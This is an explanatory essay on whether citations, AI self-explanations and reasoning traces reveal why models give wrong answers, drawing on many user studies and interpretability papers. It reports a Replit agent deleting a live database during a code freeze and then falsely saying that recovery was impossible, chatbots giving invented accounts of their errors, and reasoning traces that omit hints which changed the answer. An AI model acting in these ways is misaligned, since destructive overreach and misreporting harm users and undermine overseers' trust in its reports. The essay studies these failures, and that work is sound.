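Qwen's limit of one citation probably matters a great deal, because Qwen had to drop its original source to cite the doctored passage, while Command R+ could cite both. Neither study tested the assistants most people use today.

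### Does a moved citation prove that the original was unfaithful?

The Heath Ledger example shows that four words can move a citation, but not where the model got the answer. Perhaps the model took Ledger's name from the article both times and attached the wrong citation number on the second run. In that case, only the second citation was unfaithful.

Khan and Bhuyan raise another possibility, that the model was obeying its instructions when it cited passage 4. They had told it to answer only from the passages, and passage 4 now contained part of the claim. They haven't checked by hand how often this explains a moved citation. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, since their test assumes that adding irrelevant text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer.

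A citation that stays the same on both runs also proves little about where the answer came from. Both times, the model may have remembered that Ledger played the Joker and cited the article about him because it was the best match. The planting test therefore can't measure what share of ordinary citations are unfaithful, but it does show how easily matching words can lead the model to cite a text.

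Researchers can learn more by looking inside a model. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) tested a small open model on questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. The researchers copied parts of the model's internal calculations from one run to the other to find which parts switched the citation on or off.

Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on whether the same name, "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive parts. By strengthening the parts that encouraged citations, van Dort and Heuss restored more than 90% of the missing citations with hardly any effect on the answers. This suggests that deciding to cite and working out the answer can be partly separate processes, at least for short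 factual questions in a small model.

### Removing passages and searching the training data

Another way to test whether a passage affected the answer is to remove it and see whether the answer's probability changes. Suppose the shop's assistant receives last year's page and a page about shoe boxes, and the model gives the answer "30 days" a probability of 0.9. The probability stays at 0.9 when the page about boxes is removed, but falls to 0.2 when last year's page is removed instead. Last year's page clearly contributed to the answer, regardless of which page the assistant cited.

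ContextCite, a method MIT researchers published in 2024, removes many random combinations of sentences from the context and measures how probable the original answer is each time. It uses the results to estimate how much each sentence contributed to the answer. Trying combinations helps when two pages contain the same mistake, because removing only one of them might not change the answer.

A high score is good evidence that a sentence influenced the answer, but not that it supports the answer. The page about swaps could score highly because it misled the model. If every sentence has a low score, the answer may have come from memory, and ContextCite can't show where the model learned it. Van Dort and Heuss add that such methods often need a lot of computing and full access to the model, and that removing whole sentences can miss subtler influences. The shop's customer can't run these methods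 from a chat window.

OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, looks for the origin of an answer in the model's training data. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. It searches trillions of word pieces for exact matches with parts of the answer, highlights the longer and more distinctive matches, and shows the documents that contain them.

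Such a search can show, for instance, that an odd phrase also appears in an old forum post. But a match doesn't prove that the model learned the phrase from that document, and OLMoTrace's developers warn against assuming it does. The model may have learned the same fact from a page with different wording, which an exact search would miss. An answer as common as "30 days" could have thousands of matches, none of them from the shop. Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't run such a search on their models.

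### When changing the cited page doesn't help

Suppose the assistant answers "30 days" and cites last year's page. An employee replaces that page's text with the current policy and asks again.

Correcting the page, like taking it down, may not change the answer if the model produced 30 from memory and added the citation afterwards. The model may still answer 30 and link to the corrected page, which now gives 14. The employee can then see that the answer and its source disagree, which they couldn't when both gave 30. Someone who corrects the page without asking again will assume that the problem is solved.

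But an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the original citation was unfaithful. According to Wallat and colleagues, changing the relevant information in a faithfully cited document should change either the statement or the way the model arrives at it. The model might have taken 30 from last year's page and then, once the number was gone from there, gotten it from another document or its memory. In that case, the original citation was faithful even though the repair failed. Or the system may still be searching a saved copy of the old page.

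An unfaithful citation can cause harm long after someone has checked it. In February, when the refund period was still 30 days, the assistant could have answered from memory and cited the policy page. Nobody would have had reason to complain, because the answer was right and the page supported it. On 1 March the shop changed the page to 14 days and expected the assistant's answer to change too, but the assistant had never been using the page.

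## Can a model that answers from memory say why it was wrong?

When a model answers from memory, there is no source page to correct. A customer who asks for the refund period and gets "30 days" has no link to open. Many people then ask the assistant how it got the answer, as they would ask a shop employee.

### Where "30 days" comes from

A language model gives a score to every piece of a word that it could write next. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

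probability of a piece = e^(s / T) / (the sum of e^(s / T) over all possible pieces)

Here s is the score of a piece, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The program then draws one piece at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Suppose the model has written "The refund period in days is", and only three continuations have a real chance:

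| Next piece | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 67% | 87% |
| 14 | 1 | 24% | 12% |
| 60 | 0 | 9% | 2% |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a rule-based system can show the rule it used. The model has no equivalent rule, because its scores come from its weights, and the weights that produce "30" also help answer questions about trains and antibiotics.

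The customer also can't tell from one answer whether the model scored 30 much higher than 14. If the two scores were swapped, the assistant would still answer "30 days" about a quarter of the time. Asking again would probably correct the mistake in that case, but not when 30 has the higher score.

A model that doesn't know the policy could decline to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes why a model sometimes answers anyway. Researchers found that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku declined by default, and that recognizing a name switched this default off. The model answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the part of the model that signals a known answer, it answered that Batkin played chess. The same mistake can happen naturally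 if a model recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person. A model might similarly recognize the name of a well-known shop and fill in a common refund period.

The customer can't see any of this. Even Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand what happened on a prompt of a few dozen words, and their method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. Searching the training data, as OLMoTrace does, wouldn't establish why the model was wrong either.

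### What assistants answer when people ask

Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, searched a public collection of nearly a million ChatGPT conversations for people who noticed an error and kept pursuing it. Erdal found 24 such conversations, from 2023 and 2024, and analysed six closely. Because Erdal chose the conversations for this behaviour, they don't show how common it is. The models are also old.

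Two of the six users offered their own theory of what had gone wrong. One had asked about the asteroid Perdix and got the catalogue number 11195 instead of 8758. The user reasonably asked whether ChatGPT had hallucinated, meaning made something up. ChatGPT replied that it had not and attributed the mistake to "an error in the information provided". When the user asked where that information had come from, ChatGPT said it had no specific external source and might have mixed up two asteroids.

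The other user wanted to download the programming language Python on a locked iPad, but none of ChatGPT's links worked. "Are these fake websites you made?" the user asked. ChatGPT began its reply with "You got me there!" and apologized for misleading them, which made the links sound like a deliberate trick. A more useful explanation was at the top of the chat, where the user had pasted a long instruction telling the model to make up an answer when it didn't know one.

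A third user complained after ChatGPT gave three dead links to a laptop maker's website. ChatGPT suggested that the link might have changed "since I last checked", although it had never checked any link. Erdal calls such replies "performative accountability". The user treats the chatbot as someone who can account for a mistake, and the model writes what such a person might write.

Another of the six users corrected ChatGPT without ever asking why it was wrong. ChatGPT had repeatedly got the facts of a Canadian court case wrong, so the user pasted in 175 words about the case. When a later paragraph still contained an invented family dispute, the user told ChatGPT to rewrite it without the family, and got a satisfactory version.

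### A deleted database and a suspended chatbot

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with Replit's AI agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze that should have prevented any changes. When Lemkin asked about it, the agent replied that it had run commands without permission and had "panicked" when it saw empty results.

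Lemkin also wanted to know whether he could get the data back. According to his posts, which LatestLY reproduced, the agent answered that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also undid database changes.

The agent's answers therefore varied widely in quality. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted the data. Trying the rollback showed that the agent was wrong about recovery. But nobody could check whether anything like panic had occurred inside the model. Replit didn't need to know, because it separated development databases from live ones, which protects the live data whatever the agent's reason for deleting it.

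Lemkin learned that the agent's claim was wrong when he pressed the button. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim, but asking again might only have produced another wrong answer.

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave several accounts of its brief suspension from the social network X in August 2025. *Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears. Did Israel-Gaza Comments Spark It?* (Rizwan, 2025) reports that Grok first dismissed a screenshot of the suspension as a fake. According to an AFP report, *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*, it then attributed the suspension to its statements about genocide in Gaza, to technical bugs, to X's rules on hateful conduct, and to users who had flagged wrong answers. It also wrote that Musk and xAI were censoring it.

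Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and wrote that Grok didn't know the reason. Musk had an interest in playing the matter down, and X gave no official explanation, so one of Grok's explanations may have been right. But the decision to suspend the account was made outside the model, so Grok could only offer plausible guesses unless it had access to a record of that decision. A user who asked once would have seen one guess that wasn't labeled as a guess.

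### How a model can misdescribe its own method

A model can misdescribe its own calculations, even though it carries them out itself, unlike a decision on X's servers. Anthropic researchers asked Claude to add 36 and 59 and traced how it reached its answer, 95. One path in the model estimated roughly how large the sum was, while another worked out that it had to end in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

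Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, which describe carrying the 1, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance and developed a different method. The false explanation did no harm here because the answer was right. If the sum had been wrong, someone looking for the error would have checked a carrying step that the model never performed.

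In the refund example, the assistant might likewise say that it answered "30 days" because it relied on an outdated version of the policy. Shop employees often give that reason, so it probably appears many times in the model's training data. The explanation may be true, but the customer could have guessed this without asking, and the reply adds no evidence unless the model has some access to its own workings that an outsider lacks.

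### Do models have any access to their own states?

There is some evidence that models can detect changes in their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the pattern for a known concept to a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing a text, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The Decoder describes a trial with the pattern for text in capital letters, in which Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it seemed to detect something related to loudness or shouting. Across 50 concepts, it identified about 20%.

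Models detect a change more reliably than they identify it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), two open models often detected that researchers had added a concept but often misidentified it. They raised no false alarms in 80 trials without a change. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions whether even correct detection shows self-knowledge, since a model might be sensitive to anything irregular.

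Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found even less ability. In more than 78,000 measurements on eight fairly small open models, none could report better than chance whether someone had altered its computation. Yet the models' activations contained this information, since a simple classifier that read them was right 75% of the time for one model and 96% for another. After training for the task, a model correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones. This suggests that models could learn to report some of what happens inside them, but that ordinary training doesn't reliably teach them to.

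The most recent result is much better in one setting. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 3 nine short sentences, altered its processing of one, and asked the model which one they had altered. The largest version picked the right sentence 89.6% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. Its accuracy dropped to 37.7% when the researchers made the change a few layers further into the model.

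They also tried the classifier on an untrained version of the network with random weights. It still found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time. The alteration evidently leaves an easily detected trace, so a model may be able to report the alteration without being able to inspect its computation more generally.

Erdal argues that a chatbot's account of its own errors is inevitably misleading, which slightly overstates this evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. But none of these experiments involved asking a model why it got a fact wrong. To explain "30 days", a model would need information beyond its present state, such as which texts it learned that number from, or that it never learned the shop's policy.

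### Asking "Are you sure?"

A customer can also challenge the answer instead of asking for an explanation. Erdal describes a test in which the researchers Pütz and Esposito asked a chatbot whether 9791 is a prime number. It wrongly answered no. When they asked "Are you sure?", it apologized and answered yes. When they asked whether it was sure now, it went back to no. Each reply referred to a new examination of the number, but the chatbot seems to have changed its answer because the question expressed doubt.

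How much a challenge tells the customer depends on two rates, how often the model drops a wrong answer and how often it drops a right one. Suppose 80 of an assistant's 100 answers are right, and a challenge makes it change 15 of the 20 wrong answers but also 20 of the 80 right ones:

| After the challenge | First answer was right | First answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant keeps its answer | 60 | 5 |
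| Assistant changes its answer | 20 | 15 |

When the assistant keeps its first answer, that answer is now right 92% of the time, up from 80%. But when it changes its answer, the first one was more likely right than wrong. The customer would do worse by always accepting the new answer than by always keeping the first, even though this assistant corrects most of its mistakes. Customers also don't know these rates for the assistant they are using, and the rates may differ between a question about refunds and one about prime numbers.

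Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* recommends asking how confident a chatbot is instead. Models may misjudge their confidence too, but a report of low confidence is a good reason to distrust the answer. Results from one of Ferrara's models give this some support. The model gave the same yes-or-no answer whether or not the researchers had altered its computation, but it tended to report lower confidence when they had. When one altered run and one unaltered run were compared at random, the altered run had lower confidence about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This signal is weak and doesn't identify a cause.

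Users can challenge an answer more effectively by asking for something they can check. In another of Erdal's conversations, ChatGPT quoted a passage from the ancient Greek writer Pausanias and linked to it. The user opened the link, found a different text, and asked ChatGPT for the whole section. It produced a longer version of the invented passage. The user left without asking why, but had good reason to distrust the other nine sources on ChatGPT's list.

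### Asking again and comparing

Since the model draws each word at random, the customer can ask the same question in a new chat and see whether the answer changes. The old chat still contains "30 days", which can influence the next reply.

With the probabilities from the first table, at a temperature of 1, the chance that two fresh answers agree is:

0.67² + 0.24² + 0.09² = 0.51

So the customer would get conflicting answers about half the time, which is a useful warning. But when the two answers agree, both are nearly always the wrong answer, "30 days". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of agreement to 77% and makes the correct answer, "14 days", rarer. Agreement shows only what the model tends to write, and a model that has firmly learned the old policy will repeat it every time.

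In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) studied how people interpret such conflicts. The 252 participants first answered which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then read one, two or three AI-written passages on the question. Correct passages named the United Kingdom, and wrong ones named Germany. Participants couldn't search for information.

After controlling for other differences, such as how many passages were correct, the researchers found that participants rated the AI as less capable but understood the content better when passages conflicted. Understanding clearly improved with two passages, but not clearly with three. One participant who read three passages chose Germany because it "came out twice".

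The conflict also made people less likely to give up a correct answer:

| Passages | People who were right at first | How many switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong (one, two or three) | 19 | 18 |
| Two wrong, one right | 16 | 11 |

The groups are small, and 11 of 16 is still a majority. But almost nobody stuck with their own view when every passage was wrong, and a single dissenting passage seems to have given some people a reason to trust what they already thought.

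Lee and colleagues supplied the passages, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would think to ask twice. Getting two answers also helps people detect an error far more than it helps them diagnose it. If the customer sees "30 days" and then "14 days", they know that at least one is wrong and that the model has no firm answer. They still have to look at the receipt to find out which, if either, is right.

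### When the fault is in the conversation

Users sometimes get the wrong answer even when the model has the relevant knowledge. In a randomized trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, 1,298 people tried to work out from descriptions of medical situations what might be wrong and what to do. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever sources they liked. When given the descriptions directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

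The models' medical knowledge can't explain a gap that large. It arose partly because users left out information the model needed, much as our customer might ask about a refund without giving the purchase date. Users also misread replies or failed to pick out the right condition from them. Someone who saw only the final, wrong conclusion might blame the model's memory and switch to a model with more medical knowledge, which might change very little.

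Asking the model why it was wrong is unlikely to settle this either, because it has no access to what the user left out. Unlike a number in the weights, though, the conversation is visible to the customer, who can scroll up and see that they never mentioned when they bought the shoes, if they realize that the date matters.

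## Does reading the model's reasoning help people find the error?

Many AI assistants let users read some of the reasoning the model wrote before its answer. A customer who gets "30 days" can look through this text for the step that went wrong. How well this works depends on what the assistant shows and how people read it.

### What users can read

A reasoning trace is the full step-by-step text, and a reasoning summary is a shortened version of it. An assistant can also show an explanation that a model wrote once the answer already existed. For the same wrong answer, the three might look like this:

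| What the user sees | How it comes about | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | The model writes it before answering | "The page gives 14 days, or 30 before 1 March. They bought the shoes in April. That's before the change, so 30." |
| Summary | A model shortens the trace | "Checked the policy and compared the dates." |
| Explanation written afterwards | A model receives the answer and argues for it | "The shop allows 30 days so that customers have time to try their shoes." |

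The mistake, placing April before March, appears only in the full trace. The summary includes the comparison but not its result, and the explanation omits the comparison.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati report in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seem to be summaries of their models' reasoning, while DeepSeek shows R1's full traces. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated R1's traces as less comprehensible and more mentally demanding than summaries or explanations written afterwards. The same traces worked best for training other models, so text that helps a model isn't necessarily easy for a person to follow.

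Of the nine experienced users whom Chen and colleagues consulted for *When the Chain Breaks*, eight said they reviewed reasoning traces sometimes or often. But *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT typically keeps its reasoning in a menu that users have to open. Most experiments show participants the reasoning directly, so their results don't apply to people who never open the menu.

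### Judging whether an answer is right

Palod and colleagues gave 125 high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam. They wanted people who knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. Each person saw eight of R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every answer they judged correctly. The participants were split into five groups of 25. One group saw the answer alone, and the other four saw it with a reasoning trace, a summary, an argument for it, or arguments for and against it.

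People who saw only the answer judged 53.8% of the answers correctly, hardly better than tossing a coin. With a trace, they judged 60.4% correctly. Since half the answers were right, accuracy is the average of two rates:

accuracy = (share of right answers accepted + share of wrong answers rejected) / 2

The share of wrong answers rejected is therefore twice the accuracy minus the share of right answers accepted:

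- Answer alone: 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7%
- With a trace: 2 × 60.4 − 76.0 = 44.8%
- With arguments for and against: 2 × 60.4 − 67.7 = 53.1%

The trace made people more willing to accept right answers, but it didn't help them catch wrong ones. The paper also reports acceptance rates directly, which differ from these results by about a percentage point:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | "False trust" |
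|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| Trace | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| Summary | 66% | 51% | 44% |
| Argument in favour | 74% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and arguments in favour of an answer increase false trust. But they define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and that share was highest when people saw no explanation.

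Suppose a group judges 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If they saw only the answers, they would accept 60 right and 54 wrong ones, so 54 of the 114 accepted answers, or 47%, would be wrong. If they also saw a trace, they would accept 75 right answers and still accept 54 wrong ones. The wrong share would fall to 42%, but only because they accepted more right answers.

The conclusion makes more sense as a claim about persuasion. An argument in favour of an answer made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while a reasoning trace made them accept more right answers but did not make them more suspicious of wrong ones. Even this reading is uncertain, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the rise from 54% to 58% amounts to about four judgments.

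### Arguments for and against

People who read arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. Palod and colleagues compare this display to a reviewer who lists the strengths and weaknesses of a paper and leaves the decision to an editor. In the shop, the assistant might write that a help page gives 30 days, but that the page is from last year and another mentions a change in March. The customer would then know what to check.

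Showing arguments for and against an answer also made people doubt right answers more than showing a trace did. When half the answers were wrong, people were 60.4% accurate with either display. If an assistant were right nine times out of ten and people behaved the same way, they would judge 72% of its answers correctly with a trace and 66% with arguments for and against. Arguments on both sides might still be better for a medical question, where accepting a wrong answer can do far more harm than rejecting a right one.

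Participants preferred to read an argument for only one side. In 83% of cases, they said the argument in favour of the AI's answer had helped them understand how the AI reached it, compared with 72% for arguments on both sides and 57% for the reasoning trace. But a different model had written the argument in favour after seeing R1's answer.

People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged more answers correctly when they found it unhelpful (67%, compared with 56%). Most of the answers that came with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace may be a useful warning. A summary that removes the confusion could also remove that warning.

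### Performance and trust

Fernandes and colleagues had 559 people answer ten logic questions of the kind American law schools use for admissions. Each question had an AI chat next to it. One group saw only the AI's answers, a second saw its full reasoning traces, and a third saw summaries of its reasoning with the answers. Participants had to consult the AI at least once per question but could give a different answer from the AI's. The AI was wrong on half the questions.

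| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions people got right, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Questions they thought they got right | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

People who saw the model's full reasoning traces trusted the AI more than those who saw only answers, but did worse. The traces may not be the reason, because they came from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, while the other groups used GPT-5. Both models got five questions right, but one model's mistakes may have been more convincing than the other's. The group with traces also had to click a button to see the AI's answer.

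The comparison between summaries and answers alone is easier to interpret because both used GPT-5. Summaries increased trust but made no detectable difference to the scores. If a shop added summaries to its assistant, customers might therefore be more satisfied but still come away with the wrong refund period.

In all three groups, people's estimates of their own scores were almost unrelated to their actual scores. Those who said they planned and monitored their thinking carefully when using AI overestimated themselves slightly more than others did. People who feel sure they checked the reasoning may therefore not have checked it well.

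Participants also described how they used the chat. With full traces, 35% mainly took their answers from the AI and 31% let it guide them through the problem. Another 21% worked out an answer themselves and compared it with the AI's reasoning. About 10% found the traces a burden, including one who asked the AI to "dumb it down". With summaries, 28% mainly took the AI's answers and 29% compared them with their own. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that assistants should ask users what they think before showing them any reasoning, though they didn't test this.

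### When the user knows something the model doesn't

The customer with the receipt has information that the assistant lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, studied a similar situation with 752 people who played hiring managers. Participants used ten past hiring decisions as a guide. For each of 40 candidates, they decided whether to hire, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision.

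For the first 20 candidates, people and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the last 20, people also saw a rating for personality, which mattered more than either of the others. They knew the AI couldn't see it. The AI judged candidates better than people did in the first half but worse in the second, so people should have relied on it much less after the change.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, first half | Agreed with the AI, second half | Gain in accuracy |
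|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups relied on the AI less in the second half, but people who could read its reasoning continued to follow its advice more than the others did. They also gained less from knowing the personality rating. This was partly because the reasoning had slightly improved their decisions in the first half, when following the AI was usually sensible, which left them less room to improve.

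The length of the reasoning hardly mattered. The brief version gave one argument, and the extensive version added two more that led to the same recommendation. None of the three arguments could take personality into account. Similarly, a customer might read a careful comparison of two refund policies and forget that the assistant didn't have the date they bought their shoes.

### When the reasoning and the answer don't match

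A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, or give a wrong answer after sound reasoning. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how 68 people reacted to flawed reasoning by attaching either correct or flawed reasoning to the same answer. One question asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the AI correctly answered no. The flawed reasoning first placed Miami in California but still ended with the right answer.

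People accepted 94% of the answers with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. The second figure may overstate how often people missed the flaw, because anyone who knows where Miami is could have noticed the mistake about California and still sensibly accepted the answer.

A sentence about the AI's confidence made a bigger difference. People accepted 96% of the answers when the reasoning ended with a statement that the AI was certain, and 84% when it ended with one that the AI was unsure. The researchers had added these, so the statements didn't indicate whether the reasoning was sound. It made no significant difference whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only when people clicked a button.

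Several participants described using the reasoning to diagnose errors. One liked the reasoning because "I could see where the bad information was coming from". Others became suspicious when the reasoning seemed to point to one answer but the AI gave another.

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested whether people notice when an AI's conclusion doesn't match its reasoning. Twenty-four professionals judged AI responses to 15 critical-thinking questions. In seven of the responses, the researchers had changed the conclusion but left the reasoning intact. A shop's AI assistant would make the same mistake if it worked out that an April order falls under the new policy, then gave the old policy's answer of "30 days".

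A careful reader could have caught these errors without any outside information. But people had only an estimated 25% chance of judging a wrong response correctly when it was short, 54% when it was of medium length and 31% when it was long. Seven wrong responses are too few to establish which length is best, because one or two unusually easy questions could have raised the medium-length figure.

### Finding the faulty step

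In those experiments, people judged answers or decided whether to follow advice. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, came closer to testing diagnosis by asking 50 people to point to the faulty step. They took correct reasoning by GPT-5 and planted one error in some of it, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. In the shop, the result might look like this:

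1. The refund period fell from 30 days to 14 on 1 March.
2. The customer bought the shoes in April.
3. April comes before the change.
4. The refund period is 30 days.

With plain steps like these, people identified the faulty one 95.5% of the time. They did worse with some of the formats that they liked better:

| Format | Chosen as favourite | Found the faulty step | Saw an error where there was none |
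|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| A plan, then the steps | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A general template, then the steps | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

A plan makes reasoning look organized but gives people more text to check. The formats also differed in length and wording, so structure may not be the only reason for the gap.

The 95.5% is probably much higher than an ordinary user could expect. The reasoning averaged only about four steps, each flawed example contained exactly one error, and participants knew they were looking for one. They also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they might have read the correct working several times before reaching a flawed version. Each participant judged one example per format, and only some of these had an error, so each figure in the third column comes from fewer than 50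 judgments.

Another experiment found a lower success rate with ordinary step-by-step text. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people identified the exact faulty step 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% with an interactive diagram. Plain steps can be easier to check than a plan, but a good display can apparently make errors even easier to find.

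Participants in the study by Lim and colleagues also often disagreed about which step led most directly to the answer. Their agreement on plain steps was 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Such disagreement could make a trace with several weak steps harder to repair, because readers might not know which one to correct first.

### Errors that people don't notice

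Some errors are much easier to spot than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people an AI's moral judgment of a scene, with a picture and written reasoning. Each person saw one example and judged whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had left out an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

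People reported an error in 15.5% of the sound examples, so some of their correct answers must have been lucky. Subtracting that rate gives a rough idea of how much the planted errors stood out:

| Planted error | Reported an error | After subtracting 15.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 39.4% | 23.9 points |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 53.5 points |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50.8 points |

A contradiction or an invented detail appears in the text, but to notice a missing step, a reader has to know what should be there. Some participants may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to write down, or not counted its omission as a factual or logical error.

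Missing steps were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined the reasoning of six AI models. In the shop, the assistant might write, "The policy allows 30 days. The customer has had the shoes for 20 days. They can return them." A reader would notice the missing step only if they knew that the purchase date determines which policy applies.

Confident wording made errors harder to notice. People reported an error in 40.5% of examples with words such as "clearly" and "definitely", and in 50.4% of those with words such as "might" and "perhaps". The wording had no clear effect on how much they trusted the AI. But people who missed an error trusted it about as much as people who had read sound reasoning.

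### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

Zhu and colleagues, whose trial with 19 students found no benefit from reading justifications, use the term "error verifiability" for how well a justification helps readers judge an answer. To measure it, they first have readers judge answers without any justification. They then divide the answers into four groups and calculate how often readers judge each group correctly when they can see the justification. These figures are invented:

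| The model's answer | Judgment without the justification | Judged correctly with it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | 95% |
| Right | Incorrect | 75% |
| Wrong | Correct | 70% |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 20% |

The score is the average of the four groups:

error verifiability = (0.95 + 0.75 + 0.70 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.65

Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect set of justifications would score 1. In the last group, a justification usually can't expose a wrong answer that had fooled people.

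Zhu and colleagues used three language models as readers in most of their tests, after checking that the models' judgments agreed moderately with the students'. Across the seven models that wrote justifications, the most accurate tended to get some of the lowest scores for verifiability, mainly because readers had more trouble with their wrong answers.

Training may contribute to this. Developers often train a model to write responses that people prefer. Before one small model, Tulu 3.1, had this training, readers who saw its justifications recognized 72% of the wrong answers to school mathematics problems that they had accepted without a justification. After the training, they recognized 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made all the model's responses more fluent, including the wrong ones.

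Rewriting justifications in simpler language or numbered steps didn't reliably help. On school mathematics problems, it lowered the scores of all three models tested. Making a model sound less certain when its confidence was low didn't help much either, because its confidence was often a poor guide to whether its answer was wrong.

Adding new information worked better. For mathematics, a model compared the justification with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote it to point out where they disagreed. This raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08, but didn't work consistently for factual questions. For those, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the false ones, which raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09. If the shop's assistant wrote "The refund period is 30 days", a note that other attempts had given 14 would be a useful warning. Like asking the assistant again, comparing attempts works only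 if they differ.

### When reading helps

Reading the reasoning helps most when it has a few short steps that the reader can check. In the four-step refund example, anyone who knows the order of the months can find the mistake. In *ReTrace* (2025), people who read unedited traces judged 17 of 18 answers correctly. The questions were easy to check, though, so readers may not have needed the traces.

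The reader also needs some relevant knowledge, but more knowledge doesn't always make the reasoning more useful. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 47% of answers correctly without any reasoning and 59% with a reasoning trace. People who said they knew the answer judged 80% correctly without reasoning and only 64% with a trace. Few people were in this second group, so the drop may be due to chance, but they had less to gain from a trace.

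Someone who can't solve a problem may still be able to check one step of it. The shop's customer can see from the receipt that the assistant has the wrong purchase date without knowing the whole refund policy. If a step includes a quote from a help page, the customer can open the page. But if the reasoning includes only the claim that "the refund period is 30 days", the customer has to find a source outside the chat to check it.

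It may also help to list the important facts before reading the reasoning, such as the purchase date and the type of item. A customer can then check whether the assistant left any of them out, which is hard to notice when only following its steps.

If the customer finds the mistake about April, they can correct it and ask for a new answer. If the assistant accepts the correction but still answers "30 days", the mistake may not have caused that answer.

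## Does the written reasoning show what produced the answer?

A customer who notices that the reasoning places April before March has found a mistake, but perhaps not the reason the assistant answered "30 days". The model might have produced 30 anyway and written steps that fit it. A reasoning trace may not show what produced the answer, even though it comes before the answer and so seems more trustworthy than an explanation the model gives after a mistake.

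### Planting a hint

Researchers usually don't know what caused a model's answer, so they supply a cause by adding a hint to the question. They then check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), where the hints included attributing an answer to an expert and arranging the answers in a pattern. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these hints regularly influenced the models' answers, but the reasoning never mentioned them.

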